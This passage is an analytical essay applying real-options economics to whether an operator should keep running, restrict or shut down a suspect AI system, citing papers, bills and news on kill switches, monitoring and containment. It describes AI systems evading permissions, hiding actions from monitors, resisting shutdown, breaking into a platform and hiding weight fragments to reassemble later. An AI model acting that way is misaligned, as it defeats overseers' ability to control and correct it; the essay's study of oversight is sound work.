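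These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If both tests react to the same harmless quirk, the second adds little. The assumed share of systems that are dangerous matters even more. If 1 in 10 is dangerous, a single alarm means a 67 per cent chance of danger, but if 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is less than 2 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for advanced AI systems, so two people can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether it is strong evidence.

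### Public arguments against shutdown powers

In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposed power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned. A government spokesperson replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

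This exchange was about shutting down particular systems, not about the general pace of AI development. But the government's spokesperson said that a national switch would achieve little, whereas the options argument is that it would be better to wait for more evidence. The proposals were also aimed at more obvious dangers than a suspect system usually presents. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the version the Labour MP put to the Commons, would apply "in the event of an AI security or operational emergency", and inconclusive evidence might not qualify.

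The government later sought powers to gather evidence through a clause tabled in October, which would let it inspect AI companies and test their products, with sanctions for companies that did not comply (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This fits a policy of waiting for better information, although the quality of that information would depend on what companies have to report. Somebody waiting to decide would most want to see evidence such as near misses, but Miller, an executive whose company monitors AI agents, objects in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that companies would report these only voluntarily, if at all.

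Some technology executives come closer to the options argument. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a switch could cause disruption and economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". His warning concerns models that businesses already depend on, so it applies directly to a suspect system in service. He objects to using the switch too readily, but he also says the right safeguards can increase confidence in AI. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, told ITPro that a switch would not address every risk but would set a minimum emergency standard for developers.

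An executive at ThoughtSpot, which sells AI analytics software, goes further in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. He argues that stopping everything because one agent misbehaves would do more damage than the incident itself. He too is discussing misbehaving systems, but he proposes cutting off only that agent's access, which supports precise restrictions rather than leaving the agent alone. All three executives work for companies with a commercial interest in how businesses manage AI, and none of them measures the harm from a false alarm.

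The Indian Express (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks opposed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow down together so that safety research could catch up. That dispute is about the general pace of development, so their opposition is not evidence that they would keep a suspect system running. Someone could oppose a collective slowdown and still want a developer to switch off a model that had behaved suspiciously.

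### If the option expires

The main objection to waiting is that the argument for it assumes the option to shut down does not expire. Under the bad news principle, worse evidence does no harm to an operator who waited, because she can still switch the system off. If she has lost the power to do that, she is far worse off than if she had acted at once. Dixit's firm and the owner of the gold mine never face that risk.

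In the example with two tests, if losing control means a loss of 1,000, waiting at full operation is better than a final shutdown as long as the hazard during the wait is below about 48 per cent. If the loss is 3,000, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. If it is 10,000, even a system that passes the second test is too dangerous to keep, so there is no point in waiting for the result.

Delays in detection count against waiting for stronger evidence, which may arrive only after the operator has lost the power to act on it. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), an Arabic news report on the British decision, mentions critics who point out that some attacks by AI systems took months to discover and were largely over by then. The critics use this to argue against relying on a kill switch, which they doubt could keep up with fast-moving dangers.

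Waiting is not the best choice in every model of exit under uncertainty. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) considered a firm running a research project whose technical outcome and market value are both unpredictable. Unlike Dixit's firm, this one may abandon the project earlier than an ordinary profit test would suggest, sometimes while it still expects to make money. A suspect AI system also involves technical uncertainty, so its operator cannot assume that Dixit's wide range of inaction applies.

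Someone who wants to keep a suspect system running can reply that the hazard is low in this case. This is hard to show for an agent that has already got around its permissions, because the behaviour that raised the suspicion is also evidence that the operator's controls may fail.

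## The case for shutting down at the first credible sign

On this view, the irreversible outcome that matters most is losing control of the system. A developer that keeps the weights can restart a system it has switched off, and some of the lost customers will come back. But nobody can recall a system that has copied itself to machines its developer doesn't know about. Better evidence is useful only if the operator can still act on it, and a system that has already got around one limit may escape before the evidence arrives.

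Someone who favours early shutdown doesn't have to believe that the system is probably dangerous. In the earlier worked example, a temporary shutdown costs the current period's earnings and a fifth of the system's later value. Suppose a perfect signal arrives at the end of the period whatever the operator does. A temporary shutdown is then the better choice if the chance of misalignment is above these levels:

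| Loss if control is lost | Compared with full operation | Compared with restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.14% | 1.1% |

A benign system is worth 100 in this example, so the disaster in the bottom row is a thousand times larger than everything the system could earn. At those stakes, a suspicion of just over one per cent justifies shutting the system down rather than restricting it. As before, assuming an equally good signal makes shutdown look better than it is.

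### Does the prospect of learning favour shutdown?

Henry's irreversibility effect seems to support shutting down at the first credible sign. The effect holds if an operator who expects better information next month chooses a more reversible step today than an otherwise identical operator who doesn't. If a shutdown is easier to undo than an escape, the prospect of better evidence is a reason to switch the system off now. People who want to keep the system running use the same prospect as a reason to wait.

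Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when the effect holds. In their model, people consume c₁ of a good today and c₂ later. The good may turn out to be toxic, and a fraction δ of today's consumption still does harm in the second period. The damage is x(δc₁ + c₂), where x is unknown today, but research will reveal something about it before people choose c₂. For a suspect AI system, c₁ corresponds to how much the operator lets it run now.

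Better information has two opposing effects in this model. It lets people match their later efforts to the true danger, which favours waiting. But it also makes their later exposure depend on what the research finds, so that exposure is more uncertain today, which favours caution now.

Gollier and colleagues start from a general test that Epstein published in 1980. Let p be beliefs about the danger, and let V(c₁, p) be the best later welfare available after consuming c₁ today. Better information reduces consumption today if and only if ∂V/∂c₁, the effect of slightly more consumption today on later welfare, is concave in p. Better information spreads beliefs out around the same average, because some findings will raise the estimated danger and others will lower it. If ∂V/∂c₁ is concave in p, this spread lowers its average value.

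Epstein's test is often inconclusive when today's exposure also does direct harm, as with pollution. According to Gollier and colleagues, Ulph and Ulph showed in 1997 that the irreversibility effect can fail even in a textbook model of global warming. In some situations, the prospect of learning makes higher emissions today the better choice.

Gollier and colleagues found a sharper condition for a danger with only two possible levels, which fits a system that is either misaligned or benign. Better information justifies more caution today if people's prudence is at least twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures dislike of gambles, where v is the utility of later consumption. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much people save to protect themselves against future risks. For the standard utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, the condition requires a coefficient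 of relative risk aversion below 1.

In a numerical example with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5, going from no information to the best signal considered cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxic stock later, consumption falls below 2. With a coefficient of 2 and no such constraint, better information raises consumption today, because people who expect to handle the danger well later worry less about it now. Published estimates of the coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, so they do not settle which case applies. A very risk-averse operator may want to shut the system down because the danger frightens her, but in this model the prospect of learning more weakens her case.

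The prospect of learning more can also be a reason to delay a precaution, if the precaution is hard to undo. Gollier and colleagues cite a 1996 model by Kolstad in which this happens because society cannot quickly scale back its investment in pollution control. A shutdown that permanently drives customers away is similarly hard to undo.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later concluded, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a condition that is easier to apply: the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility.

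The worked example, with a loss of 1,000, illustrates that condition. A perfect signal is worth 80 to an operator who has kept the system fully running for a period. It is worth 81 to one who has switched the system off temporarily without reducing its later value, but only about 65 if the shutdown has destroyed a fifth of that value. Losing little more than one per cent of the later value is enough to make the signal worth less after a shutdown than after full operation. The case for early shutdown therefore has to rest mainly on the size of the possible loss and the hazard during the wait, as in the table above.

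### Can monitoring make it safe to wait?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a result that seems to show that close monitoring cannot make it safe to wait when the worst outcomes are possible. They model an AI agent that, for example, trades securities or writes code. Some of its misbehaviour builds up gradually, and monitors can catch that in time if they check often enough. In their trading example, the agent needs 20 seconds to reach its risk limit. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects a violation after about 3.5 seconds, but one that checks every 30 seconds is too slow.

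The agent may also do something irreversible at any moment, such as sending a payment or deleting a live database. Nagaraj and Lee assume that such an act takes no time and that its hazard, Λ, depends only on which actions are available to the agent. Nothing the operator does while the agent is running changes Λ. The chance of a catastrophe within a time T is then

1 − exp(−ΛT)

under every policy of monitoring and intervention. At the earlier hazard of one per cent a week, it stays at about 41 per cent over a year whether the operator has one monitor or a hundred.

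The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that no action during operation can change the hazard, which implies that no such action can change the chance of catastrophe. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations agree with the formula, but they don't test the assumption because they are built so that catastrophes arrive independently of the operator's policy.

Taken literally, the assumption implies that a shutdown is as useless as a monitor, because the paper counts halting the agent among the interventions that leave Λ unchanged. Nagaraj and Lee defend this on the grounds that the operator learns of the irreversible act only when it happens, which is too late. That is true if the act is the operator's first warning, but a suspect system has by definition given an earlier one. If she switches the agent off after ten weeks, it can do nothing in the other 42, and the chance of catastrophe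 over the year falls from 41 to about 10 per cent.

The paper is also inconsistent about permissions. It recommends removing dangerous actions from the agent's reach before deployment, which lowers Λ. For example, a trading gateway can reject oversized orders, or a customer-service agent can be given no authority to issue payments. Yet the paper classes revoking a permission while the agent is running as a runtime control, which it assumes does not lower Λ. Revoking an agent's authority to issue payments stops it from issuing any more, whether this happens before or after deployment. If three quarters of the hazard comes from one permission, removing that permission at the start of the year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 41 to about 12 per cent.

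Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result fails if the irreversible act takes time, since a monitor may then be able to interrupt it. They recommend creating such delays on purpose, through confirmation steps or waiting periods before a payment becomes final, which are also partial restrictions. The result is still a reason not to leave a dangerous permission in place and rely on someone to notice its misuse, but it gives no reason to prefer full shutdown to removing the permission.

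*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the number of actions an AI system takes. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss over a million actions is 63 per cent. The paper proposes barring the system from making irreversible decisions, which is again a restriction.

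A better argument for full shutdown is that the operator may not know what the system can do. Nagaraj and Lee's hazard depends on the actions available to the agent, and a system that has already evaded its permissions has more of them than its operator intended. If she revokes only the permissions she knows about, she may leave a dangerous action available. A working full shutdown removes every action, including those she has not discovered.

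### Stopping before the danger is proven

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and its researchers want to stop early on a much larger scale. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development before it reaches dangerous levels, possibly for decades. Because the political will for a halt is missing, they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option an Off Switch, which consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world.

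Building the switch would not commit anyone to using it immediately. But Barnett and Scher want the decision to use it to rely on forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses". They accept that a warning shot, such as an AI system trying and failing to do something its developers never intended, could persuade governments to act, but only if humanity survives it. They also think that being able to stop individual rogue systems is not enough, because they expect the science of controlling AI to need far more time than an emergency response would provide.

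MIRI's position has stayed much the same since. *Announcing* (2026), a June update, again sets the halt apart from the three other scenarios MIRI's researchers had compared, including a US government race to build advanced AI.

These proposals are about AI development as a whole, so they don't say what an operator should do with one suspect system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous advances but keep current, safe applications available. The operator of a suspect system doesn't know whether it is safe. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be costly, and they leave how to balance false alarms against missed dangers as an open research question. Their argument supports acting before there is proof, but not shutting down every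 system at its first alarm. It depends on their belief that superintelligent AI would escape human control by default. Someone who shares that belief and thinks the suspect system is close to that level should use the bottom row of the table, or one that would fall below it.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the choice. An AI company's oversight committee receives inconclusive evidence that the company's most capable system is working against it, while a rival is close behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system after some superficial fixes, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of the system coordinate. Investigators then find better evidence, and the company shuts the system down and returns to an older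 model. Both endings are fiction, so neither is evidence about what would happen. But even the hopeful ending starts with a partial restriction, which works because the system has not yet escaped and the company goes on to investigate and shut it down.

### Would the policy last?

A rule of shutting down at every credible sign could cause so many shutdowns that the operator abandons it. The test described earlier, which wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe systems each week, would stop a safe system 2.6 times a year on average. If each shutdown destroyed a fifth of the system's remaining value, about 56 per cent would be left after a year. An operator who tolerated only three false alarms would abandon the rule after about 60 weeks, and the system would then have no protection when a real danger appeared.

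Supporters of the rule can reply that a system which keeps setting off credible alarms is not ready for use. This is a good reply if most of the alarms are true. But if 1 in 100 systems is dangerous, as assumed earlier, about 85 per cent of flagged systems are safe, so frequent alarms would mostly show that the test is poor.

A better reply is to set a higher standard for what counts as credible. Suppose the operator runs two independent tests every week and shuts the system down only when both raise an alarm. The operator would then shut down a safe system about once in eight years instead of 2.6 times a year, and the third false alarm would come after about 23 years. But the pair would catch 81 per cent of dangerous systems in a given week, compared with 90 per cent for one test. False alarms will be more frequent if the tests share a weakness.

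## The case for restricting in steps

Supporters of partial restriction argue that the operator of a suspect AI system does not have to accept an irreversible outcome yet. She can limit the system, then return it to full operation if it turns out to be benign or shut it down if it doesn't. Owners of mines, ships and factories have long used a similar state between running and scrapping them, and economists have worked out when it is worthwhile.

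### Mothballing

Economists call paying to keep an idle plant in working order "mothballing", as with the temporarily shut gold mine. *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (Brennan and Schwartz, 1985) analyses this choice for a mine. Chapter 7 of the textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) covers it with oil tankers as an example. The owner needs three revenue thresholds: one at which she idles the plant, a higher one at which she restarts it, and one below both at which she scraps it.

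Suppose the firm in the earlier example of Dixit's model, which costs 100 a year to run, can also idle its plant. Restarting it costs 100, idling and scrapping it are free, and a scrapped plant never comes back. The thresholds then depend on the cost of keeping the plant idle:

| Yearly cost of staying idle | Revenue at which she idles it | Revenue at which she restarts it | Revenue at which she scraps it |
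|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 142 | Never |
| 5 | 71 | 136 | 23 |
| 10 | 67 | 129 | 32 |
| 20 | 59 | 117 | 43 |
| 30 | 51 | 104 | 49 |
| 32 or more | Never | – | 50 |

If the owner could not idle the plant, she would run it at a loss until revenue fell to 50 and then scrap it. If she can idle it for 10 a year, she stops running it sooner, when revenue falls to 67, and scraps it later, when revenue falls to 32. Idling therefore lets her respond to moderately bad news without doing anything permanent, and wait for much worse news before scrapping the plant. The case for restricting an AI system in steps depends on the same advantage.

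The middle state has to be cheap to stay in and to leave. If restarting the plant costs 100, the owner scraps it without idling it first once idling costs about 32 a year. If restarting costs 500, that threshold falls to about 21. She may also skip idling after a sudden shock. If idling cost 10 and revenue fell overnight from 80 to 20, she would have no reason to idle the plant before scrapping it. Similarly, conclusive evidence that an AI system is trying to escape would justify shutting it down fully without restricting it first.

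Strictly, mothballing corresponds to a full shutdown with the weights stored. A restricted system keeps running, so it still earns money and poses some danger. In the earlier example, a restricted period earned 4 and carried an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 2. If losing control would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss rises to 20 and the restriction has a net cost of 16 a period.

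### A speed limit for a risky technology

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give a more recent argument for moving in steps. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, such as an AI system, and a regulator sets the rules. Neither knows at first whether the technology is safe.

There are two ways to learn about the technology's effects. Learning by doing comes from scaling up, because wider use reveals more of them. Learning by waiting comes from keeping the scale fixed as time passes, for example when a side effect takes a year to appear. Learning by doing is risky because the company can never reduce the scale again, while learning by waiting delays the gains.

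A small example shows how the two interact. Suppose the technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Each unit of scale brings a gain of 1 per period if it is safe and does harm of 5 per period if it is dangerous. The maximum scale is 10 units, there are two periods, and people learn whether the technology is safe after the first period if at least one unit is in use. Going straight to the maximum has an expected value of 8. Starting with one unit, and expanding only if the technology proves safe, has an expected value of 8.9. Starting with nothing has an expected value of only 4, because nobody learns anything before the second period.

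Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator can raise as evidence comes in. The company may choose any scale up to the cap without penalty. To set the cap, the regulator works out what scale she would choose at each date if she ran the technology herself, using only the evidence she has.

The company may know more than the regulator does and may want different things. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company takes on risk more readily than society would, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They prove in Theorem 1 that no tax or other rule in their model gives the regulator a better worst case than the speed limit, when the company could have any private information and any preferences of this kind.

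If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the scale herself, so no rule can guarantee her a better result than that. A company with extra information may stay below the cap, but because it is more willing than society to take risks, it will do so only when its information would make society want to hold back too. The company's private knowledge therefore cannot make the regulator's result worse than the guaranteed one.

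Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator would keep to her own rule. A threat of heavy fines next year has little effect if everyone expects her to waive them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that both has the full guarantee of Theorem 1 and would never leave her with reason to switch to a clearly better rule, whatever has happened in the meantime. She therefore does not need to commit to it in advance.

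Both theorems assume that scale can never fall, so they apply to slowing an expansion, not to withdrawing a system already in wide use. The benefit of caution depends heavily on this assumption. In the small example, if the company could cut its scale to zero after bad news, going straight to the maximum would be worth 13 and starting with one unit only 9.4. An AI operator can usually remove users or permissions the next day, but she cannot reverse an escape, which the model leaves out.

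The theorems are more useful for the decision to lift a restriction. Each time the operator gives more users access to a suspect system or restores one of its permissions, she is scaling up something that may be dangerous. If wider use is hard to reverse, perhaps because customers build their products around the system, she has a reason to raise the limits gradually and set the pace according to new evidence.

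Koh and Sanguanmoo also say their results extend to dangers that people can fix over time, as long as fixing them is no easier at larger scales. A restriction can then give people time to repair the system as well as study it. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### What a small commitment has to change

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a pilot project that earns nothing at the time and whose only benefit is improving what the company can do at the later decision. A cautious first step is therefore not valuable merely because it is small.

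In one of the paper's examples, a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's ability to use AI by half. The pilot is worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for full deployment. If the pilot taught the company nothing, it would be worth −0.106, less than either alternative. The figures are illustrative, and the author works for a firm that invests in AI.

An operator should choose a restriction partly for what it will let her do later. Suppose a system has been opening unexplained connections to outside servers. Halving the number of prompts each customer may send would probably reduce the number of connections without revealing their cause. Forcing all connections through a gateway that records and can block them would lower the danger and help investigators find the cause. The operator would then be better placed either to reopen the system or to shut it down.

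The paper also warns that a pilot can become a recurring expense unless the company states in advance which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right way to restrict an AI system, and the right time to stop, depend on why it is dangerous. He writes about catastrophes in which AI systems are already operating outside human control, but distinguishing systems by why they are dangerous is also useful earlier, when a system is only suspect.

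In an accidental loss of control, nothing is working against the operator. For example, several AI systems might react to one another faster than people can supervise them and use up a market's cash or a grid's power. The danger ends when somebody breaks the links between them. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, which are automatic measures that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors use them to shut down when readings leave the safe range. He adds that an AI circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker is compromised, and that systems should restart in a diagnostic "safe mode".

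In an adversarial loss of control, the system adapts to whatever its operators do. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps, starting with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next steps are to cut networks and computing power, and the last is to shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the previous step did, and stays in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone.

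Containment limits what a system can do without removing whatever made it dangerous, so lifting it too early, in Gruetzemacher's words, "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions". He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are relaxing their measures, the program reassembles the system and restarts it.

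Lifting a restriction early also raises the risk of escape in the worked example. A misaligned system has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping over six restricted periods. If the operator restricts it for five periods and then returns it to full operation for the sixth because nothing has gone wrong, the chance rises to about 28 per cent.

The operator of a suspect system usually doesn't know whether she is dealing with a software bug or an adversary. If she mistakes a bug for an adversary, she keeps a harmless system restricted for too long, while the opposite mistake leads her to lift the restriction and give the system another chance to escape. When a loss of control would be far worse than a long restriction, she should keep the restriction until somebody has found the cause. Gruetzemacher gives her little help in finding it, because he leaves detection and most of verification outside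 his framework, even though his rule for ending an escalation depends on verification. He also argues from analogy and hypothetical cases and doesn't test the framework on real incidents.

At least one developer has adopted something close to a circuit breaker. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI changed its procedures after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own assessment.

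False alarms do much less harm if each one leads only to a short pause. At the earlier rate of about 2.6 false alarms a year, a safe system that stops for a day each time loses less than one per cent of its running time. A pause can also be limited to part of a system's activity. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that can halt a single request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account.

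### Graded powers in US bills

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would write some of these steps into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which the House recorded as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system.

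The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down such systems. In the text that Lieu published, the duty is somewhat different. Companies would have to be able to:

- stop the system from producing outputs;
- cut off user access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

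These requirements do not include throttling, which is one of the graded measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring but could decide against. Throttling here means changing the rate of outputs, user access or the supply of computing power. The other graded measures are disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not define suspension or shutdown, so regulators would have to decide how the two differ.

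The graded measures apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk", which describes a suspect system well. The Secretary can give orders only after determining that an incident has occurred. The bill defines incidents broadly, including cases where a system hides an action from a monitor, interferes with an instruction to shut it down or changes its safety restrictions without permission, as long as this happens outside structured testing. Some suspect systems will already have done one of these things, but inconclusive evidence may not be enough for the Secretary to determine that they have. The bill would probably not cover a model that its developer has never offered to outsiders.

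An order under the bill would keep a restart possible, because the company would have to preserve the system's weights and operating records. But the order would have no end date or review date. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to court within 60 days. The bill provides for an audit to check that the company has obeyed, but not for a test of whether the danger has passed.

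A rival proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary would not have to wait for an incident, but weak evidence about a suspect system might not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

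Senators have also disagreed about whether to wait for more information. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch and let companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt because he wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

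None of these bills had become law by late September, and ITPro warned that the president might not sign one for months. Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a different one, which senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the AI Kill Switch Act partly because he fears companies might meet the legal requirement and do nothing more. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls this "a sort of false baseline of safety". A list of graded measures could have the same effect if an operator imposes the mildest one and feels she has done her duty.

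### The terms of a good restriction

Supporters of restriction can answer much of this criticism by attaching conditions. The restriction must lower the hazard enough to justify the lost earnings. In the worked example with a perfect signal, the operator loses 6 in earnings, so the restriction must cut a misaligned system's hazard from 20 per cent to below 14 per cent. A limit on customers is unlikely to achieve this if the system can escape without a customer's help.

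The restricted system must also produce a useful signal, and the operator needs to know when to expect it. Suppose that losing control would cost 10,000, that each restricted period drives away a twentieth of the system's remaining future business, and that a perfect signal will eventually arrive. Restriction is then better than an immediate, final shutdown if the signal arrives within four periods, but worse if it arrives in the fifth. The operator should therefore set a review date when imposing the restriction, and decide in advance what to do if the signal hasn't arrived by then. Extending the restriction should require a new justification.

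Finally, she must still be able to escalate. The earlier values of 83 for restriction and 64.8 for a temporary shutdown, with a loss of 1,000, assume that a shutdown always follows when the signal shows misalignment. If there is more than about a 19 per cent chance that it won't, because the switch fails or nobody is willing to use it, the temporary shutdown becomes the better choice, since a system that is already off stays off if nobody acts.

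## The case against treating the decision as an option

Supporters of waiting, early shutdown and restriction use different figures in much the same calculation. Others object to the calculation itself, drawing on literature that is mostly about companies and new products. Some of the objections in that literature are harder to answer when the project is a suspect AI system.

### When nothing counts as failure

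In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) contrast financial options with product development. The holder of a financial option cannot make the underlying share more valuable, and she can see its market price whatever she does, so she can only wait. A company developing a new product learns by acting, and what it learns suggests more things to try. A product that fails in one market may sell in another, and a technology that misses its target may reach it with another year's work. The company can therefore never prove that a project cannot work, although it can prove that one does.

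Most real options also lack a fixed expiry date, so the company has to choose how long to keep trying, and that choice turns into a negotiation. Executives who oversee many projects can accept losing one, but a project's own managers have their careers tied to it. At one high-technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but repeatedly spared. Investing in stages is valuable because the company can stop, and a company that never stops loses that value.

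An operator who renews a restriction month after month can also end up keeping the system without ever deciding to. Suppose she restricts a system that has been opening unexplained connections, and says she will shut it down if they continue. They continue, but the engineers have a patch. A month later there are half as many connections, and the team proposes counting only those that carry data. Each step is reasonable, but the connections have continued and she still hasn't shut the system down.

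In the earlier worked example, restricting the system for one period and then acting on a perfect signal was worth 83. If the operator instead returns the system to full operation regardless of the signal, restriction is worth −15. Repeatedly delaying a shutdown also reduces the value of restriction. Suppose that each time the evidence favours a shutdown, there is an 80 per cent chance that the team gets one more restricted period. With a loss of 1,000, this lowers the value of restriction only from 83 to about 77. With a loss of 10,000, it lowers the value from 65 to about −6, so the operator would have done better to shut the system down permanently at the start.

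Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the project's scope, milestones and deadline in advance. They doubt that a whole firm can hold itself to these limits, because ignoring new information may be irrational when the time comes, but they think it can hold its subunits to them. By analogy, a chief executive can extend a deadline she sets for herself, but a developer's board could bind the team that runs a suspect system, and a government could bind the developer.

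McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) replied in the same journal issue with *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They object that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what the firm knew then, and should change as the firm learns. They also see abandonment as one kind of flexibility, alongside changing a project's scale or designing it for other uses. They regard failure to stop as a management fault that a firm can correct in other ways, such as having people who did not start the project evaluate it, publishing a spending limit, or making failure less damaging to careers.

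Their example is a team planning to offer services over Bluetooth. The first plan required a large irreversible investment in public places. McGrath helped the team redesign it as a series of small projects for paying customers, which kept sunk costs low. The company later moved the work into an existing business and closed the venture. An operator could similarly use the restricted period to make a shutdown cheaper, for instance by refusing new customers and moving existing ones to a backup model.

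Two other replies in the issue were also more hopeful about organisations. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that firms invent rules of thumb to counter their biases. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that runaway commitment is mainly a problem outside unregulated, profit-making firms. However, Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, later described it at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics treated the difficulty as only a matter of implementation and ignored what a firm gives up when it makes itself stop efficiently.

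For a suspect AI system, that trade-off favours firmer criteria than a company would want for a new product, because an operator who keeps the system running too long may lose control of it, whereas a company that keeps a bad project too long wastes money. The criteria will still sometimes need to change, as McGrath and colleagues argue. The operator can allow for this by requiring someone outside the team to approve any change before the next results arrive.

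McGrath and colleagues define real options much more broadly than Adner and Levinthal do, but they too say that a valuable option combines a large possible gain with a contained loss. Nobody has shown that the loss from a dangerous AI system is contained, so their reply also leaves this objection to treating the decision as an option unanswered.

### When nobody knows the odds

Every calculation so far has used a probability of misalignment, but nobody has measured one for a real system. When people don't know the probabilities, economists call it ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty. In Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on drawing red from the first urn.

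A common way to model this caution is to give the decision-maker a set of plausible probabilities instead of one. She values each action f at its worst expected result over that set,

U(f) = min E_q[u(f)], taken over every probability q in the set,

and chooses the action with the highest U. The effect on timing depends on which outcomes are ambiguous.

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory to use it. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 40 this year, then 150 next year in a boom or 30 in a slump. With even odds and no interest, building now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 25, so the firm builds. If the firm knows only that the chance of a boom is between 30 and 70 per cent, and plans for the worst case, building now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 15, so it waits.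 This ambiguity about the odds lowers the value of the patent, whereas more ordinary risk would raise it, but both favour waiting.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) shows that ambiguity can also hasten action. In its example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today and will rise or fall by half in each of two periods. She waits for two rises if she trusts that the odds are even, but invests after the first if she fears that the chance of a rise may be only one in four. Her uncertainty ends when she invests, so ambiguity lowers only the value of waiting. The patent owner's uncertainty continues after the factory opens, so ambiguity lowers the value of building more than the value of waiting.

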